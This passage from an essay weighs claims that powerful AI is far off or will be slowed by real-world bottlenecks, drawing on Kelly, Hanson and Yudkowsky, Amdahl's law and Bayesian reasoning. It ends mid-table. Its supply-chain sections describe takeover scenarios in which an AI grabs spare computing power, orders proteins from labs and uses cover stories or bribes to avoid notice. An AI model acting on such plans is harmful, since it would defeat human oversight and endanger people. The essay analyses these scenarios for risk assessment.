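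Other groups expect AI much sooner. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that the median forecast for a general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median answer in an open online survey was 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. The respondents chose to take part and are probably more interested in fast AI progress than most people, so their answers show how much forecasts depend on who is asked.

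Recent short-term forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The 2026 panel expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that almost the only people who had been too optimistic were the leaders of AI companies, and only slightly.

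The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd notes that in December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. It solved one in September 2026, 28 years earlier. Todd had expected more of AI than most people did, but gave only a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

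### Erosion and refutation

Claims that powerful AI is far off become less credible when well-informed people come to expect it sooner, but those people could all be wrong again, as Simon and Good were. Only an event can refute such a claim, as one has refuted the forecast about mathematics. Ng's claim and Brooks's similar one have only become less credible.

The arrival of AGI, as the 2026 panel defined it, would refute outright most claims that powerful AI is far off. Under that definition, a company would have to sell an AI system that outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Ng's claim is harder to refute, because he spoke of AI that turns evil. An event that clearly refuted him might be the disaster itself, so anyone who wants to know in time has to look for earlier signs.

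The most useful early sign would be AI taking over AI research, since this is how Good expected an intelligence explosion to begin. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Its test is whether a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters revised their dates after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR's estimate deserves more weight than the revised dates, because it measures current progress, while experts have a poor record of predicting dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who shortened their timelines in the same weeks, but notes that many sceptics remain.

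### From "far off" to "no need to prepare"

Even a correct forecast that powerful AI is far off does not show that safety work can wait. If powerful AI is 40 years away and making it safe takes 30, work has to start within 10 years. If the safety work takes 50, it should have started already. Yampolskiy's point that safety may take longer to achieve than powerful AI is therefore an answer to Ng even if Ng was right that powerful AI is far off.

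Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive makes waiting riskier. The researchers who gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, four years after they answered, so even someone who accepted their forecast could not count on having 24 years.

Comparing AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is misleading because a planet fills up slowly and in plain view, and people can stop moving there, while an intelligence explosion might leave little time between the first clear sign and the danger. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion from March 2015 about "unfriendly" AI, one commenter objected that Ng had compared AI risk to a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. Another pointed out that he had not considered whether the work might be worth doing even if it went slowly.

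Ng had a better argument: he did not know how to work on the problem productively. That objection does not depend on how far away the danger is. It has some force, because anyone who had believed Simon in 1960 and spent twenty years making rule-following programs safe would have learned little about today's neural networks. But some preparation does not depend on how the machines work. Agreements between countries, for example, take years to negotiate whatever kind of AI they cover. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

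Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, took a middle position, according to the same 2015 discussion. He thought human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was, and that people should discuss those issues but not act yet. This is reasonable if people can tell when AI is getting near. But researchers who thought in late 2024 that a mathematical breakthrough was 30 years away saw it happen in less than two.

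In the 2023 survey, AI researchers as a group thought it would probably be more than two decades before machines could outdo people at every task, but they still broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks of AI should have a higher priority. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

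## Claims that the world will slow AI down

Kevin Kelly accepted most of what Dreyfus and Ng doubted, but he disagreed with what people expected to happen once intelligent machines arrived. In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, he saw nothing in the universe or the human mind that would prevent people from building a machine as intelligent as themselves, and he thought they could probably build a more intelligent one. He bet that it would come from Google and thought it "very possible" that it would arrive by 2045 or long before.

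Some people expected a smarter-than-human AI to transform the world within days. In one scenario that Kelly quotes, the AI takes over all the spare computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later it works out how artificial proteins fold, a kind of problem on which AI has since made great progress. It then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices. In Kelly's own scenario, people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, who hoped to live long enough for such a machine to cure ageing. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

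### Kelly's argument step by step

Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. His case against it has six steps:

1. People can probably build a machine more intelligent than themselves, perhaps before 2045.
2. Nobody, however intelligent, can solve problems such as ageing just by thinking about what people already know, because too much of the necessary data is missing.
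3. Getting the missing data takes experiments.
4. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because cells and bodies work at their own pace.
5. A simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates, but somebody has to check it against the real thing, which does not speed up.
6. So there will be no instant discoveries when a smarter-than-human AI appears.

Kelly supports the third step with an example from physics. He thinks that if the best physicists became 1,000 times smarter but had no particle collider, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. He doesn't deny that AI will speed up science, and he hopes it will do so significantly.

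In the second step, Kelly writes that "no intelligence, no matter how super duper" could work out the human body from the scientific literature. The obstacle he describes is a shortage of evidence, which would hold back a person just as much as a machine, rather than a limit on what AI can do. His argument doesn't depend on AI being far away either, since the cells would grow at the same speed if the machine arrived in 2030 or 2100 instead of 2045.

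Kelly's fourth step is plainly true of any single experiment. His second is doubtful, because nobody knows how much an exceptionally intelligent reader could learn from existing scientific data. He also says little about how many experiments a discovery takes, which mostly determines the length of the delay.

### The arithmetic of a step that nobody can hurry

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of delay, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a fraction p of the time a job takes goes on work that can become faster, and that this work becomes s times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

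1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-year research project might involve four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would cut the thinking to about a day and a half, but the waiting would still take six years, so the project would be only about 1.67 times faster. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people would save less than two more days.

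The result changes if the AI can also cut the waiting, for example by choosing better experiments or running several at once.

| Years of thinking | Years of waiting | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 6 | 6.004 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 0.004 | 3 | 3.004 | 3.33 |
| 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.604 | 16.6 |

Once thinking takes almost no time, halving the waiting roughly doubles the speed of the whole project. Kelly's opponents therefore need to show that machines can get by with less waiting, not just that they will think very fast.

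How much six years of experiments can be shortened depends on whether the experiments need one another's results. Suppose there are twelve experiments of six months each. If they are independent, twelve laboratories can run them all at once and finish in six months. If each depends on the one before, extra laboratories don't help, and the researcher has to shorten the experiments or skip some. A researcher who planned well enough to need only four would finish in two years.

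The split between thinking and waiting also differs from field to field. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Total Nano Domination* asked how much of current research time goes to thinking and how much to computer simulations and physical experiments, and wondered whether researchers who thought faster would get results from the Large Hadron Collider any sooner. If thinking took up nine years of a ten-year project instead of four, making it 1,000 times faster would speed up the whole project about tenfold. So people can't use Amdahl's law to work out how much the world will slow AI down until they have measured the split for a particular kind of work.

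### Weak, middle and strong claims

People who say that the world will slow AI down may mean one of three things. The weak claim is that bottlenecks will cause some delay. The middle claim is that they will cap the speed of change at a stated level, such as ten times the present speed. The strong claim is that the delay will be enough to prevent danger.

| Version | Nearest thing in Kelly's essay | What is left of the argument for AI risk if the claim is true |
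|---|---|---|
| Weak | There will be no "instant discoveries" | All of it |
| Middle | Immortality will take "many generations of experiments", though he gives no general speed | Most of it, unless the cap is low enough for people to keep up |
| Strong | "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax" | Very little |

Only the strong claim rebuts the argument for AI risk. Chalmers's premises already allow for decades, so a delay of several years doesn't contradict them. Machines with the wrong goals could still gain power even if it took them ten years instead of ten days.

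A delay can prevent this only if three things are true. It has to hold up the steps that would make an AI dangerous, not just the ones that would make it useful. It has to last longer than people need to notice the problem and agree on what to do. And people have to use the time. Kelly explains why immortality will take many experiments and tells his readers in the next sentence to relax, but he doesn't argue for any of these three conditions.

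Kelly was writing mainly about the hopes of people who expected a superintelligent machine to make them immortal. Some of them, like Kurzweil, were trying to stay alive until it arrived. His essay does not discuss a machine that turns against people. If others now use it as an answer to AI risk, they are partly responsible for the mistake.

A moderate claim that the world will slow AI down can still leave plenty of room for danger. The abstract of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, progress would be 20 times faster than usual. A sceptic who had predicted that progress would be capped at that speed would be right, yet governments would have one year to deal with changes that would normally take 20. The dangers the paper lists include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies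 that rely on AI.

People often offer evidence for the weak claim, that the world will slow AI down somewhat, as if it supported the strong claim, that the delay will keep us safe. They may point out that clinical trials take years, or that most companies are slow to change how they work. Such delays are real, and researchers have measured some of them, but they show only that useful tools take time to be adopted. To argue that delays will keep us safe, a sceptic also needs to say how long they will last and why they will hold up a dangerous machine.

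### Can experiments go faster?

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much data it takes to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

Its main evidence on the first question is that people have often had everything they needed for a discovery and failed to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. Perhaps a better mind would also find cures in data biologists already have.

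These examples show that a lack of data isn't always what holds people back, but they are easy to pick out with hindsight. To find out which of a thousand possible machines would fly, a Roman would have had to build some of them, which is Kelly's point.

The reply also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to store. The study shows how little data a conclusion can take, but the participants must have seen pictures of Napoleon before, so they were adding 168 bits to a great deal that they already knew. The example suggests that a few experiments could be enough in a field where scientists are close to an answer, but it doesn't show whether they are close to understanding ageing.

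*Think Twice* is more convincing on the second question. It lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more out of each one, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. One robotic system could already test 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. *Think Twice* also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand.

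These methods overcome different obstacles. The robot helps when experiments are independent of each other, but it doesn't shorten any of them. Better choices can reduce the number of experiments needed when each depends on the last. Neither makes a mouse age faster, but researchers could look for early signs that a treatment is working instead of waiting for the mouse to die. They would first have to check that those signs predict a longer life.

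Kelly may also have been wrong about what has to happen before people can live much longer. *Think Twice* suggests that doctors might not need to fully understand how cells work to repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up. This seems to be the best point in the reply, because Amdahl's law limits the speed of a fixed set of steps, and a more intelligent researcher might find a different route with fewer slow ones.

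The Second World War provides a rough test of how far effort alone can speed up research. According to *Think Twice*, radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years, and innovation was perhaps three to four times faster than before the war. The reply admits that this figure is subjective, and it is probably too high, since work on radar and jets began before the war. If the figure is right, Amdahl's law implies that the steps nobody could hurry took up at most a quarter to a third of the time such work took in peacetime. That would leave a lot of room to go faster, though far less than the scenario Kelly mocked would require.

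The reply does not refute the weak claim. It concedes that scientists will still need physical experiments to check their models, and that nobody knows whether curing ageing would be hard for a superintelligence. It goes too far when it suggests that such a machine might measure its calendar "in microseconds rather than months". The machine may think that fast, but its experiments would still have to wait for cells that take a day to divide.

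A reader who commented on a repost of Kelly's *Thinkism* argued that experimenting on a detailed computer model of part of the world, known as a digital twin, is a form of thinking. Economists, biologists and astrophysicists already use such models. Kelly's fifth step is a partial reply, because somebody still has to check the model. But the model doesn't have to be checked again for every use. Engineers can design a bridge by calculation because earlier engineers tested the laws and materials they rely on. So the delay should shrink as a field matures and be longest where the models are poor, as they are for the human body.

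### Hanson and Yudkowsky on supply chains

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online how fast an AI could improve itself, an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). As Hanson summarised it, Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks, largely by its own efforts. Hanson doubted this mainly because he thought nobody produces much alone.

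He had made the case in 1999 in *Dreams of Autarky* ("autarky" means self-sufficiency). He thought that people who write about the future tend to imagine space colonies, factories and AI projects that can do without the rest of the world, as small tribes once did. In reality, each group relies on the specialised work of many others. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead.

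Hanson also gave an economic reason why production does not naturally become local. The output of a plant that processes bulk materials grows roughly with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the volume costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. An AI that tried to make everything for itself in a small space would give up these savings. If it bought from others, it would depend on them, and they might notice what it was doing.

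Yudkowsky replied that this dependence could end. In *Total Nano Domination*, he imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because making more computers would have required chip factories that did not yet exist. But a machine that could build almost anything out of atoms, including copies of itself, could make what it needed without existing factories. Once a technology has "swallowed" its supply chain, as he puts it, each improvement can lead to the next without waiting for anyone outside.

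But Yudkowsky did not think this would remove every delay. He cited a calculation that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but pointed out that their owner would still need weapons or another means of control, which would take a lot of design work. He thought design and debugging would stay slow even after manufacturing became easy. He also expected self-copying to arrive gradually. A machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from elsewhere, which would give other countries time to catch up.

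In the debate, Yudkowsky himself made a version of Amdahl's point, observing that automating one operation brings only a small gain while people still control many of the others. Suppose a process has ten steps of equal length, and automation cuts the time for a step to almost nothing. Automating one step makes the process 1.11 times faster, five steps make it twice as fast, and nine make it ten times as fast. If people are the only bottleneck, the process can therefore speed up slowly for a long time and then very suddenly when the tenth step is automated. This sudden jump doesn't happen if the tenth step is a chemical reaction that automation can't shorten.

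He was less persuasive when he defended his timescale of a week. He argued that a week sounds short to a human but is long enough for a two-gigahertz processor to perform about 10¹⁵ sequential operations. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a machine could do much thinking in a week, but it does not address Kelly's objection, because a week-long experiment would still take a week.

Hanson doubted that one AI would suddenly overtake everybody else, but he thought machine intelligence might lead the world economy to double in between a week and a month, compared with roughly 16 years at the time. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Someone who accepts all of Hanson's bottlenecks could therefore still expect the world to change faster than any government could keep up with.

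They also disagreed about whether people would be safe in such an economy. Yudkowsky feared that even if many AIs advanced together, they would find people too slow to bother with and agree to cut them out. Hanson replied that the AIs would rely on law and property to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily destroy people while preserving those institutions. If people are the bottleneck, the AIs have a reason to work around them, so Hanson's reply makes safety depend on the strength of the institutions rather than on bottlenecks slowing AI down.

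### Harm may need fewer slow steps

Kelly chose ageing and particle physics as his examples, which are among the slowest kinds of research. A treatment for ageing has to work in most people, for decades, without serious side effects, and its makers have to prove this to doctors and regulators. Someone building a weapon needs it to work, but doesn't need to know its long-term side effects or ask for approval.

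Some harmful actions need hardly any experiments in the physical world. Someone trying to break into a computer can test a method on a copy of its software and see the result in seconds. Persuading or bribing somebody may take an afternoon. For such work, thinking may take closer to 90% of the time than 40%, with waiting taking up the rest. Bottlenecks could then slow medicine much more than attacks, delaying the benefits of AI while leaving much of the danger.

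*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that growth in gross domestic product may be a poor guide to when particular technologies will arrive, including biological weapons or tiny machines that an AI could use to take over the world. Slow economic growth is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous technology is far off.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how many physical steps an AI takeover would require. Hanson said that the more manufacturing depends on distant suppliers, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that a socially skilled AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes, and that a laboratory would probably fill an order for proteins without alarm. When Hanson said that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins, Yudkowsky asked why. He regarded ribosomes, the parts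 of cells that build proteins from genetic instructions, as general-purpose factories that can copy themselves.

Hanson's last reply seems the stronger. A week-old machine that had only ordered some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky did not show that anyone could do this without years of trial and error, and his own remarks about debugging suggest that it would be hard. But this objection applies only to one plan. An AI that controlled money or had a government's help could use existing industry instead of having to invent a new one in secret.

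Harmful plans also have their own bottlenecks. An AI cannot rehearse taking over the world the way a company can repeatedly test a medicine, because somebody might notice. People will resist, and they can deliberately add delays, such as requiring laboratories to check who is ordering proteins and why. Such measures are the best support for a strong bottleneck claim, because they specifically slow harmful work. But they exist only if somebody who takes the danger seriously sets them up, so they are a poor reason to worry less.

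### Two restatements from 2026

Kelly wrote about what an AI could do once it existed, and *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies a similar argument to building one. Many people in the AI industry expect an intelligence explosion inside a data centre once AI can do AI research by itself. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but doubts it can come about this way, because getting good at most things takes practice, and most practice takes place in the outside world.

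According to Reed, the necessary data mostly does not exist. The internet has plenty of writing about how to run a company, but few records of every step someone took in running one. He compares training on such writing to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A program that learns more from each example would not solve this, since there may be no relevant examples. He thinks simulation would not solve it either. Customers reveal whether they want a product only when someone offers it to them, so an isolated AI has nothing to base the simulation on.

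The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed fears that an isolated AI would keep improving on its own tests without improving at the real tasks. He cites a programming test on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept.

Reed's account fits AI's success in mathematics, where a system can practise on formal proofs inside a data centre. It also limits his argument, and Reed makes an exception for programming because the text of a program is the task itself. Much of computer hacking is the same kind of work, so an AI might become dangerously good at hacking long before it could run a company. The bottleneck should also ease as companies use AI and collect data from that use. Reed himself says the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years, and he offers his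 argument as a reason to change AI policy, not to abandon it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, come closer to Kelly's original subject in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers what might follow human-level AI. Like Kelly, they do not assume that a superintelligence could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. They also leave open the possibility that AI will change society no faster than people can adapt, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend in "AI as Normal Technology". But they think it would be wise to prepare for a series of great changes in science and technology.

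They describe the future speed of progress as a race between two trends. They estimate that computing power grows about 11-fold each year, with better hardware multiplying it by 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and more efficient programs by 3. But each further advance in a field may take more research than the last. This obstacle would keep growing, unlike the fixed delay that Amdahl's law describes.

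Small differences between such trends have large effects over time. Suppose research in some field grows by 40 per cent a year, while the amount needed for each advance grows by 30 per cent. The rate of advances then rises by about 8 per cent a year and roughly doubles in ten years. If the amount needed grows by 50 per cent instead, the rate roughly halves in ten years. After one year, the two cases differ by only about 14 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a field where nobody agrees on what counts as one advance. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat the size of the bottlenecks as an open research question.

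## Why new capabilities do not test bottleneck claims

Nobody can check Kelly's forecast about the arrival of a smarter-than-human AI until such an AI exists. Most bottleneck claims about very capable AI have the same problem, because they have the same form:

*If AI reaches level A, change B will still take at least time T.*

In Kelly's case, A is a machine smarter than any person, B might be a cure for ageing, and T is the years that experiments on living things take. Until AI reaches A, the absence of a cure is no evidence for Kelly. After that, a cure before T has passed would refute the claim, but nobody can confirm the claim until then. If the machine arrives in 2030 and a sceptic said a cure would take "at least 30 years" from that point, nobody can say the sceptic was right until 2060.

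A sceptic who predicts a long delay runs a bigger risk of being wrong than one who predicts a short delay, because "at least 30 years" can be proved wrong at any time in those 30 years and "at least two years" only in the first two. "It will take time" is almost impossible to prove wrong because it gives no number.

### Conditional bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared conditional statements to conditional bets. Suppose someone bets that, if it rains on Saturday, the football match will end in a draw. They win if it rains and the match is a draw, lose if it rains and one team wins, and get their money back if it stays dry. Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that de Finetti gave conditional statements three corresponding values: true, false and null.

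Introductory logic courses usually teach a different rule, that "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. By that rule, Kelly's forecast has been true since 2008 just because nobody has built the machine. Anyone who says such forecasts have "held up so far" makes a similar mistake, because they count the forecasts as successes before they could have failed.

A sceptic has to add dates to turn a bottleneck claim into a bet. For example, the sceptic might bet that if an AI system can plan experiments on ageing better than any human team by the end of 2030, there will still be no treatment on sale before 2045 that adds ten years to the average life.

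| Does AI reach the stated level by the end of 2030? | Is the treatment on sale before 2045? | Result | When people will know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The sceptic wins | 2045 |
| Yes | Yes | The sceptic loses | The day it goes on sale |
| No | Either | The bet is off | The end of 2030 |

Many forecasts about the effects of AI will probably end in the bottom row. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predicted what would happen to growth, inequality and employment if AI made exceptionally rapid progress by 2030, a scenario they gave a 14 per cent chance. If that estimate is right, there is an 86 per cent chance that nobody will be able to score those predictions.

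People may also disagree about whether the condition has been met. The journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock describe this problem in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011). An expert's prediction about the result of a policy can be scored only if a government enacts the policy exactly as the expert intended. Governments usually enact something similar instead, so the expert can easily explain away a failure.

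"Human-level AI" is open to even more interpretations than most policies, because AI's abilities are so uneven. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but that August it was still far from able to organise a wedding. Gardner and Tetlock want forecasts to pass "the clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future would know whether the forecast came true without asking what the forecaster meant. "Smarter than any human" is far too vague to pass, and even "better than any human team at planning experiments on ageing" would need more detail, such as who judges the plans and how.

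### What each kind of evidence should do to a belief

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how far an observation should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the observation was if the belief is true, compared with how likely it was if the belief is false.

Someone might have been 50 per cent confident in 2025 that no machine could contribute an important idea to the proof of a famous conjecture. That confidence should have fallen to zero when Claude contributed one, which would have had no chance of happening if the belief were true.

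Now consider someone who is 50 per cent confident that curing ageing will take decades even with superhuman AI. Suppose this person had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The proof that Alpöge announced that November required no cells, patients or permits, so the chance was 10 per cent whether or not ageing takes decades to cure. Their confidence after the proof should be

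(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5,

which is what it was before. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to say, in a 2025 guide in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that a breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view that AI's effects will be gradual.

There are two exceptions. Rapid AI progress counts against a claimed bottleneck on building AI, because the bottleneck would make such progress less likely. If rapid progress had a 20 per cent chance with the bottleneck and a 50 per cent chance without it, confidence in the bottleneck should fall from 50 to 29 per cent. A demonstration can also count against a claimed bottleneck on acting with AI if it involves the slow step itself. An AI that discovered a drug with a tenth of the usual experiments would be evidence against Kelly's claim, but an AI that won a mathematics contest would not.

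Once AI has reached the stated level, waiting provides evidence, but very little at first. Suppose someone thinks a change is equally likely to take decades or about five years. The chance that the first two years pass without the change is 99 per cent if it takes decades and 80 per cent if it takes about five years. After two years without it, their confidence that it will take decades should rise from 50 per cent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.8), or about 55 per cent. The table continues the example with made-up but reasonable figures.

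| Quiet years since AI reached the level | Chance of this if the change takes decades | Chance of this if it takes about five years | Confidence that it takes decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| 4 | 97% | 45% | 68% |
| 6 | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| 8 | 93% | 5% | 95% |

An early change would be much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose the change came within the first two years, which has a 1 per cent chance if the delay is long and a 20 per cent chance on the other view. Confidence in the long delay should then drop from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. So a sceptic who believes in a long delay should expect to gain a little confidence each year, but would lose nearly all of it if the change came early.

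Quiet years are even less informative if it is uncertain whether AI has reached the stated level. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that AI had reached it when the two years began, and a 70 per cent chance that it still has not, the chance of two quiet years is 99.7 per cent on the long-delay view and 94 per cent on the other. Confidence in the long delay should then rise from 50 per cent to only 51.5. Two years without a great change are therefore hardly any evidence for bottlenecks unless one can also show that AI was already capable of causing such a change.

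### Untestable, untested and unaffected

Critics sometimes call bottleneck claims unfalsifiable, which confuses three different problems.

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* reproduces an ancient example from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. Galen, a physician to Roman emperors, wrote that everyone who drank a certain remedy recovered quickly, apart from those it did not help, who all died. He concluded that "it fails only in incurable cases", a claim consistent with any patient's recovery or death.

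A claim is untested if some observation would count against it but nobody has yet been able to make that observation. Kelly's forecast is untested in this sense. It would be wrong if a smarter-than-human AI appeared and a cure for ageing followed within a week.

A claim that one kind of evidence cannot test may still be testable by another. A survey of hospitals could show how quickly they adopt new tools, but improvements in chess programs could not. Most capability demonstrations do not test bottleneck claims for the same reason, which is no cause for suspicion. It becomes a problem only if sceptics treat the claims' survival through ten years of demonstrations as evidence for them.

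What would count against a bottleneck claim depends on how strong it is.

| Strength | Example | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Even a superhuman AI will not bring instant cures | Doctors cure patients with a new treatment within days of an AI first proposing it |
| Middle | AI will make drug development at most ten times faster | Drugs that used to take ten years from idea to approval routinely take six months |
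| Strong | Delays will give people time to stop a dangerous AI | In realistic trials, AI systems complete every slow step of a harmful plan before the defenders notice |

The weak claim is so modest that we would learn very little from confirming it. The middle claim is the easiest to test because it contains a number. Nobody can safely test the strong claim in full, since the clearest evidence against it would be a disaster, but trials with willing defenders could test parts of it. Those trials would provide more evidence about danger than any number of delayed clinical trials.

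Some believers in bottlenecks have said what would prove them wrong. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss their differences with the people behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They agree that if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade, their own view will have failed or stopped being useful. But this test combines development with deployment. If no strong AGI is in use by late 2035, the world may have been slow to adopt it, or nobody may have managed to build it. Only slow adoption would support a bottleneck on acting with AI.

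In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a plan to track when AI systems cross the capability thresholds that would allow large effects in various fields. They expect this to "much more acutely stress" their claims about barriers outside the technology. A bet on those claims would take effect only once a system crossed such a threshold.

### Searle's Chinese room

Like bottleneck objections, Searle's Chinese room argument has survived every advance in AI since 1980. Searle argued that a program could not understand Chinese, even if it could converse in it, so no conversation, however good, could count against him. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain mathematical sentence about itself. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this inability does not limit what intelligent machines can do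 in practice either.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew testable predictions from both arguments by finding the intuition behind each one and working out what it would mean for people trying to build AI. Lucas seems to have felt that self-reference is a real obstacle for machines, so he should expect advanced AI systems to have trouble with it.

Searle's paper offered more material for a prediction, because he also criticised the AI research of his time. He objected to John McCarthy's remark that even a machine as simple as a thermostat can have beliefs. His argument also applies to programs such as SHRDLU, which could respond sensibly to "pick up a big red block". Its symbols had names like "red" and "block", but the names gave it no grasp of red things or blocks outside its own small world. Armstrong and colleagues drew from this the prediction that symbolic AI would not succeed.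 They judged it correct, since researchers had moved away from symbolic methods after the 1980s.

They also took from Searle the prediction that philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI. They judged this correct on the same evidence, which seems generous because a prediction that something "may help" rules out very little. Researchers also did not need philosophers to settle what understanding is before building large neural networks.

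Their other prediction from Searle, that brain-like components would give an AI project an advantage, assumes that simulating understanding is harder without actually having it. The prediction applies only if the projects are equal in other ways, and companies have spent far more on digital chips than on brain-like parts. The fact that today's leading AI systems run on ordinary digital chips therefore doesn't test this prediction either.

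Armstrong and colleagues mention Schopenhauer's advice for winning arguments, which was to stretch an opponent's claim as far as possible and narrow one's own. Someone who draws predictions from an old text can do either without noticing, so they should look for the most reasonable version of the argument that events could refute, whether or not they agree with it.

The same method can test Kelly's claim. If slow experiments are the bottleneck in science, AI should speed up fields that need few of them much more than fields that need many. Researchers can test that prediction before superhuman AI exists. AI's great success in mathematics fits it, but also fits the idea that AI does best where a computer can check the answers. A better test would compare two laboratory sciences where answers are equally easy to check but experiments take minutes in one and months in the other.

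Searle's claim has survived because it is about what goes on inside a machine, so no change in the outside world could refute it. Kelly's is about the outside world and has survived because the machine it concerns does not exist yet, so it can be tested once that machine is built.

### Rescuing a failed forecast

Even after a forecast fails a test, its supporters can try to save it. Popper pointed out that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption afterwards or reinterpreting it. He thought that such an ad hoc rescue lowered or destroyed the theory's scientific standing.

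Popper objected only to new assumptions that made a theory harder to test. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. One of them, Urbain Le Verrier, later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both assumptions were respectable, including the one that failed, because astronomers could test each by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be.

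A bottleneck sceptic could face the same choice. Suppose AI produces a cure in one year instead of the predicted ten, and the sceptic replies that this happened only because regulators waived the usual trials. That reply is fair if the sceptic also predicts that cures will still take years when regulators require trials. But if the sceptic finds a new excuse for each fast cure, no result can count against the claim, as with Galen's remedy.

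Tetlock studied how often experts make such excuses. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events and comparing them with what happened. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* notes that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. When their forecasts failed, many of them said that they had nearly been right, that it was better to have erred on the side of caution, or that the period was too short. CXO Advisory's review of the book also lists bad luck among the defences. Gardner and Tetlock recall that others insisted the conditions behind their forecasts had never come about.

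Both sides of the argument about AI could use all of these.

| Defence | A sceptic, after a fast change | Someone who expected a fast change, after a slow one |
|---|---|---|
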